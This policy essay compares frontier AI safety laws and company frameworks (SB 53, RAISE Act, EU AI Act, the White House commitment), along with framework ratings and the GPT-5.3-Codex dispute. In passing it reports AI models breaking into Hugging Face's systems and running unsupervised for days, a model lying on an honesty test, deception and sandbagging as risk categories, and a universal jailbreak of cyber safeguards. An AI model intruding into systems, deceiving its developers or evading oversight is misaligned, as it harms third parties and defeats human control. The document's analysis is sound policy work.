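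This definition excludes information only if people can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't argue that its model's answers are harmless because a rival's chatbot gives the same ones. Anthropic first adopted much the same baseline in 2023 but has since relaxed it, so California's rule on this point is now firmer than Anthropic's.

The incident deadlines are fixed minimum duties because they bind every frontier developer, regardless of its revenue or how dangerous its model is. But few events count as critical safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign state had stolen its weights but not yet used them. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is injured, provided the deception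 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur during a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53's penalties are weak. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act, although employees who suffer retaliation can go to court. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

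### What revenue and computing power measure

The revenue tier is a simple form of resource scaling, with one step at $500 million. It suits duties that are mostly paperwork better than the duty to have and follow a safety framework, since a small company's model may be just as dangerous. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

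Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing is in the lower tier, even if it could easily pay for a safety team.

The compute threshold is a rough proxy for hazard. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, whereas it can only test for dangerous capabilities afterwards. But the proxy gets worse as algorithms improve. In the example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's 10^26-operation model next year with about a third of the compute:

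10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations

The new model would be just as dangerous but outside the law. After a little over two years, 10^25 operations would be enough.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General set them by regulation. Under the final law, only the Legislature can change them, so the thresholds could easily fall behind the technology.

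### The company still writes much of the standard

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the risks of using models internally. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so it decides for itself what to commit to. A company that set its danger threshold very high, or explained that it rarely used outside assessors, would probably still have a valid framework.

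The law requires a company to follow its framework once it is published. This is the law's main achievement, because breaking a promise in the framework can now lead to a penalty as well as embarrassment. The requirement also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one.

SB 53 still lets a developer weaken its framework, but after a material change the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The requirement resembles one part of non-retrogression, though SB 53 sets no test for whether the justification is good enough. It would at least discourage unexplained deletions like Anthropic's removal of nuclear dangers from its voluntary policy.

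California had considered a stricter rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53 as a pared-down successor to that bill. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is also vague, but a court could have decided what it meant without relying on the company's own definition.

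Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the milder law, SB 53, in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing it. They argue that governments face an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may lock in policies that don't work and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence for public bodies to check. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

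This is a reasonable start, particularly since Anthropic's own precise testing rules went out of date within about a year. But SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. It does not require an external audit, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, no express power to inspect a developer. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

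They also treat several basic questions as still open in November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect. These include which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The answers will determine how much the fixed duties require in practice. If officials accept a two-page framework, for example, every large developer could easily meet the minimum.

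The public will have little direct evidence of how well the system works, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, beginning on 1 January 2027. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a detailed report could help attackers, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether a low number of reported incidents reflects safety or poor reporting.

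### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, lost its strictest provision before taking effect. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments with lawmakers. The amended act largely follows SB 53, but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

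The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk too. Computing power therefore only determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make its case first, much as widespread hunger determines who must argue first under the UN Committee's 1990 test of the minimum core.

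Developers of these models must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The duties to mitigate and to secure are substantive, because a developer cannot meet them just by describing its approach. They still depend on judgement, since "adequate" security is much stronger for a highly dangerous model than for a mildly dangerous one. The law imposes these duties on every developer in the category, but what they require scales with the hazard.

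| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Resource threshold for the fuller duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | None |
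| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Generally 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU scales its maximum fine, but not its basic duties, to a company's resources. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that SB 53 does not give to anyone.

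The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and it fixes some of the content that California leaves open. Signatories must consider four categories of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, and give the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their models. But each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk it will accept, so companies write an important part of the standard even in the EU. A regulator with power to act can read the full version and challenge it.

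### Why companies now publish two policies

Anthropic and OpenAI use separate documents, not Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to comply with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its own compliance framework in May 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise kept its voluntary policy to cover practices that exceed or differ from what regulators require.

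These are good reasons, but the separation also gives OpenAI a legal advantage. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework". OpenAI has named a different document as that framework, which makes it harder for the Attorney General to enforce the promises in its voluntary policy.

For example, the two documents describe almost the same ability in OpenAI's most dangerous category for cyber capabilities, but they set different duties for OpenAI when a model has it.

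| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for legal compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Further development | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | No express halt; OpenAI may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Release | Only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable, after further safeguards if necessary |

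Releasing a Tier 3 model despite an unacceptable risk would violate the compliance document that California's law requires OpenAI to follow. Continuing to train the model without a Critical standard would violate the halt rule, but it isn't clear that it would violate the compliance document. So the law covers OpenAI's promise about release, though OpenAI judges which risks are acceptable. It probably doesn't directly cover OpenAI's strictest promise about development.

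Statements about the voluntary policy can still fall under the law. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply if OpenAI announced that it had halted training when it had not. But it would be hard to use against a company that sincerely promised to halt and later changed its mind.

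The compliance document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers harm on the scale of 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The EU Code made OpenAI address this risk again, but did not make it set a threshold. OpenAI has defined no risk tiers for manipulation, and says that measures such as monitoring after release may be more useful than tests before it.

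The compliance document also promises very little on outside assessment. Under it, OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators. This is still a legitimate description of an approach under SB 53.

### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which some reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

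1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
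4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

All four are fixed minimum duties in form because they apply to every signatory, with no capability threshold or competitor clause. As written, they also go further than SB 53, which requires neither an external audit nor a board committee. But only the first specifies a result, which is that models should not break into systems. The other three set up layers of checking without defining what the checkers should look for.

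Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* includes the comparison "almost like a constitution". But the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them anyway. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

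*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. These dates make the commitment much easier to check, but none applies to the auditors' conclusions, and the companies may hire the auditors a month before the standards exist. The standards are internal to each company, and the White House did not set them.

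The agreement has had a mixed reception. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Duball reports that Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

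Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the agreement doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its safety controls audited by the firm that helped design them, or exclude its worst risks from the audit, and still claim to have met the commitment. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and clear statements of what an audit left out. She also wants smaller developers to be able to afford audits, and expectations to match the risks. Her proposal would combine a fixed duty to have an audit with a duty to make it more thorough as the hazard grows.

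California law could give the agreement some indirect force. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" in its framework, which it is legally obliged to follow. If the six companies agree on standards for audits, for instance, they will have to explain in their frameworks how they approach those standards. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor for catastrophic risks could also violate the ban on misleading statements.

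### Proposals for a federal law

Whether a federal minimum would strengthen the existing ones depends on its content. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This overlooks the EU's requirement that developers mitigate systemic risks, but it's a fair criticism of the American laws. ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards, with input from companies, and to require adequate safeguards for any model that tests show to be dangerous.

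Such a law would need common hazard levels, meaning thresholds with the same definition and consequences for every developer. Companies now define even similar thresholds differently. For known biological threats, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google considers whether the help adds expected harm on a severe scale, so a model could cross one threshold and not the other. Neither ARI's conditions nor Altman and Brockman's proposal defines common levels, though ARI's conditions point towards them.

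The US government has already intervened without any such scale. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model when a developer violates the standards or the model poses a substantial danger to the public. With published levels, companies could know in advance what would stop a release, and a government would find it harder to favour one company over another.

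ARI also wants independent checks on compliance. There is no mature market for private AI audits yet, so ARI would have the government do the checks at first and later transfer some of the work to approved private firms. The government could still step in if those firms failed. This would avoid a weakness of the Joint Commitment, which lets each company choose its own auditor.

Federal preemption, which replaces state rules with a national one, is the most contentious part. It would spare developers from following several state laws, but a weak federal statute could remove California's duties without imposing equivalent ones, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. ARI would allow preemption only if the federal law met all of ARI's conditions, and then only for the functions that Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Complying with the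 federal law would not protect a company from other claims.

Duball notes that Congress has tried before to preempt state AI laws. But by late September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force.

SB 53 offers a narrower way to avoid duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. It can also designate federal guidance that isn't binding by itself. If a developer chose to follow that guidance and then failed to meet it, the developer would violate California law.

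## Can anyone enforce these commitments, and what does the evidence show?

Nobody outside an AI company can reliably make it keep its safety commitments. Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a large developer for breaking its own published framework. However, a detailed complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 has led to no known official finding. Most of the pressure on companies comes from watchdogs, journalists and raters, who can embarrass them but have no power to make them comply.

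There are four main obstacles to enforcing these commitments. A promise may be too vague to break, or the company may be the only one that knows whether it has broken the promise. The company's executives may have the final say on what the promise requires. And there may be no outsider with the power to act on a breach.

### How each obstacle works

xAI stated in a 2025 framework that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". An outsider could hardly prove a breach of that clause, because it sets no standard except xAI's own view of what is appropriate. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the clause and also records promises that became weaker over time. Google once wrote that its safety case for a model "will be updated" through further testing. In version 3.0 of its framework, safety cases "may be updated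 if deemed necessary", so Google can now leave a safety case unchanged without breaking its commitment.

Companies can also have discretion over who sees the facts. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI "may also provide" unredacted versions of its safety publications to outside testers or government agencies, so they could check the full evidence only if xAI agreed. Even officials with legal powers may start with little information. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, state attorneys general relied on "facts already in the public record" when they warned OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They also quoted a report that OpenAI's tests generated so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, which, if correct, means that OpenAI itself did not always have the facts.

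OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows company leaders to "approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. They could therefore release a model against the group's advice without breaking the framework, although the board could reverse the decision. Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils, but version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

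Clear wording and a known test result are not enough if nobody can act on them. xAI's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a public honesty test. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts on its own. Her argument is persuasive, but SB 53 was not yet in force and no outsider could make xAI withdraw the model.

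### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI measured how much companies commit to in their published frameworks. They assessed the twelve frameworks available in October 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

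Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the practice, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if its approach is exemplary. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two others then checked the results for consistency.

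The overall scores are low. In the revised text from 2026, they range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and G42 came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The answer was 54%, three times the median. (The first version of the study gave a top score of 35% and a combined score of 52%.)

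| Area | Median | Highest score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The last column helps distinguish practices that companies have neglected from those that nobody has worked out. Governance has the highest combined score, probably because board committees, risk officers and internal audits are familiar from banking and other industries. A company that copied everyone else's best work on risk analysis would still score 39%, so better methods may not exist yet.

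No company had stated its maximum acceptable risk as a combination of probability and harm. OpenAI, for example, puts figures on severe harm but does not specify what probability of it would be too high. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits for deployment safeguards, such as the largest share of attacks that may succeed. Nine of the twelve scored zero for looking for previously unknown types of risk. None scored above 50% for promises to halt development if safeguards fall short.

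These scores have serious limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The study covers documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short framework can score worse than a careless one with a long one. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised to share test results. A company can also still earn points with a bad process or a threshold set far too high. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean it is a third of the way to being safe. Many scores depend on judgement, though the researchers published their reasons for each one.

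SaferAI may also have a conflict of interest, since it helped write the G42 framework that came third. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Smaller developers may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's framework demands, encourages, allows or discourages. They reach the harsher conclusion, which they state in their title: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. A framework can describe good safeguards in detail without guaranteeing mitigation, because it can still let executives decide whether those safeguards are enough.

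### A second rating, and an early warning

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a company survey. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and before OpenAI declared Astra Critical. Five companies appear in both ratings.

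| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Both studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest and xAI lowest among these five companies. Both also find too few quantitative thresholds, too few independent audits, and unclear authority over decisions. They disagree about Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute this mainly to their own focus on explicit promises, since Google's framework used more discretionary wording while Meta's described its risk scenarios in more detail.

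The agreement is useful confirmation, but it is not fully independent because the raters read many of the same documents. One of the seven panellists, Sneha Revanur, also runs Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has accused OpenAI of not following its framework.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable alternative. Anthropic's promise has clearly eroded, but Meta's case is less clear because its April 2026 framework made the condition for resuming development stricter in one respect, by requiring safeguards to be in place and tested.

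Much of this criticism is nearly two years old. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (January 2025), Pistillo grouped researchers' complaints into three demands, for policies that were more specific, broader and easier to verify. He noted that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. The UK government had already recommended thresholds clear enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

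Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed that standards bodies draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it becomes dangerous. Every company would test for them. Pistillo also proposed that companies make safety cases at set points in a model's development and deployment, and use the results to revise their safeguards and policies.

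Companies have adopted more of the second proposal than the first. Google promises a safety case when a model reaches a critical level, Anthropic publishes structured arguments in its Risk Reports, and OpenAI now describes safety cases for training as an aspiration. Policies have also broadened in some respects. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, covers sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories. But the leading developers still define their own thresholds, so an outsider cannot easily use one company's test results to check another's. xAI has also removed its two numerical limits, and Meta calls its refusal rates illustrative.

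### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out and was taking precautions.

For models with High cyber capability, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These should catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and argued that this also violated SB 53.

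OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction, and OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

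The table of thresholds in OpenAI's framework has separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass technical controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column, which contains the requirement, has no such condition.

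Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher says that Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, agreed. OpenAI's interpretation has some support, because the risk column links the danger from a misaligned model to long-range autonomy. Ten months before the dispute, the LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed these safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, but added the word "probably". The critics' reading is still the better one. A company that wants a condition to limit a safeguard should put it in the requirement, and OpenAI could have clarified the text before releasing the model.

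What an outsider would have to prove depends on which reading is right. On the critics' reading, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach when it wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Anyone could compare that statement with the framework.

On OpenAI's reading, the critics would have to show that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. Because the trigger was ambiguous, a question that outsiders could have answered from public documents came to depend on OpenAI's evidence and judgement. The missing test would have counted against the company under the German constitutional court's disclosure rule.

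OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust way to rule that out either. It had some evidence that the model might have this autonomy, because the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. This does not show that the model could carry out an attack without human direction, but it should have made OpenAI more cautious.

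The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As far as the public knows, no official has decided who was right.

The argument resumed after the July break-in, when OpenAI's models reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the responsible model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, which would have triggered the halt rule. Vague wording again made the question hard to settle, because the Critical threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that the ones used against Hugging Face might not qualify.

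OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards by requiring an alignment evaluation of Astra before broader internal use. But it has apparently not published the clearer wording it promised in February, since the April 2025 framework still seems to be in force. Its separate compliance document would also make a similar complaint harder to bring now.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the July break-in fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules in California's law, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI relied partly on consumer-protection law, which does not depend on how a company words its safety framework.

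### What outside reviewers have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's February and August Risk Reports are the closest thing to an independent check on a company's factual claims. So far, METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning and confidence more than its conclusion that the models were not yet catastrophically dangerous.

METR could make these criticisms because it saw private evidence that outside raters normally cannot see. But these reviews cover only one company and mainly one kind of risk. A review is also much less useful when readers cannot follow its evidence, as happened with METR's heavily redacted October study. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

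Outsiders who test models face a similar limit, because the company decides what to do about the results. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around safeguards on many different requests, in about ten hours. Within 200 attempts per request, it worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. Testers in OpenAI's own campaign found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI decided, perhaps reasonably, that those six need not delay the release, since it had other protections, including monitoring users' accounts.

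### The case for flexibility

Defenders of loose commitments argue that the science of testing AI is too young for rigid rules. Anthropic's early testing rules did go out of date quickly. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 may benefit from leaving technical standards to people who understand the technology. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but it is much less suitable if regulators and the public need to hold the company to the framework.

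Uncertainty about testing is a good reason not to fix a precise capability threshold for the next decade. But companies already know how to name the person who approves a release and how to let an auditor publish findings freely, so this uncertainty is a poor reason to omit those duties. Standards can also be flexible without companies writing their own. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit body writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Such a body could revise a testing standard as the science improved, without letting each company decide when to relax it.

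Another reply is that reputation already changes behaviour. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to put reputational pressure on companies, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after publishing a more detailed framework. But legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching, so Meta might have improved its framework anyway. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, which suggests that bad grades don't lead every company to improve.

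After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that the request could also hinder competitors. Embarrassment may well have contributed, though it is hard to separate from commercial interest.

Companies can also respond to public questions with an explanation but little evidence. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, as its framework seemed to require. Gallagher says a spokesperson first replied that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that the new version had passed further safety tests. Seven days after the update, Google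 released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had been running on that model all along.

The most serious defence is that strict rules can discourage honest reporting. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI faced a similar incentive with GPT-5.3-Codex, because a finding of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards the company lacked.

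But this pressure comes from combining a strict rule with self-assessment. Giving the decision to an independent evaluator would reduce the pressure without loosening the rule and weakening its protection. A company would still have a reason to withhold evidence, so the evaluator would need a right to see it.

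## Does the comparison with rights law hold, and what would a policy built on it contain?

The structure of rights law carries over reasonably well to AI companies. Like a state, a developer can owe some duties immediately and others gradually. But the measure for increasing the gradual duties does not carry over, because a developer's duties have to grow first with the danger of its models and only then with its wealth.

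Nobody appears to have proposed applying the minimum core and progressive realisation to AI developers. The nearest work is about states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a duty on governments to regulate AI, mainly from the right to life. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) discusses progressive realisation, but as a way to allow for differences between rich and poor countries. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) starts from rights against interference, which is a different part of the law. The comparison and the model policy here are therefore reconstructed from the legal doctrine and the companies' own commitments.

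### What carries over

Procedural duties carry over most easily from rights law. Even the poorest state must count the people whose rights are unmet and plan to reach them. Likewise, a developer can test its models, publish the results and report accidents even if no one yet knows how to make a very capable model safe.

Reversing the burden of proof may make even more sense for developers than for states. Under the UN Committee's 1990 test, a state with many hungry people is presumed to be in breach until it accounts for its resources. Similarly, a developer that could not show its model was below a danger level would have to treat the model as having reached that level. The developer runs the tests and keeps the results, so the burden would fall on the party that has the evidence, and developers could no longer avoid safeguards by testing poorly. OpenAI followed roughly this rule for GPT-5.3-Codex's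 cyber abilities, but not for its autonomy.

Non-retrogression, a presumption against weakening commitments, would fill a gap. According to ARI, the three leading developers have all retreated from safety commitments or found ways round them in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it. A developer could still weaken its policy, but it would have to show why it needed the change, what else it had considered and when the weaker rule would end. Someone outside the company would have to judge the answers, because otherwise the presumption would require little more than a published explanation.

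Rights monitors also compare each country with the best result at its income level. SaferAI's study of twelve safety frameworks includes a crude equivalent, the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. As a share of that benchmark, Anthropic's 34% becomes 63% (34 ÷ 54) and the median score of 18% becomes 33%. Adjusting these figures for resources would be hard because there are too few developers to estimate the best result at each level of resources reliably. A high relative score would also mean little if the best existing practice was poor.

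The minimum core carries over least well to AI. It sets a level of something people need, such as food or shelter. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a maximum tolerable risk, which none of the twelve companies had properly defined.

### Wealth or danger?

The most serious difference is that rights law requires more of a state as it gets richer, whereas frontier safety policies require more of a developer as its models get more dangerous. If AI companies copied rights law exactly, the poorest developer could run a dangerous model with the least protection.

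The best reply is that other branches of international law also combine common duties with duties that grow with risk. One example began with Nauru, a Pacific island state that in 2008 was sponsoring a company that wanted to work on the deep seabed. Nauru then had fewer than 10,000 people and a GDP of $34 million, according to the American Society of International Law. In 2010 it asked the international seabed regulator to seek a legal opinion on a sponsoring state's duties.

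In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that riskier activities call for stricter diligence, and that sponsoring states have the same general duties whether they are rich or poor. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up in poor ones to escape regulation, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. The tribunal made one exception, which is that developed states may have to apply the precautionary approach more strictly, because the text behind that duty refers to states' capabilities. It made no such exception for the duty to follow best environmental practices.

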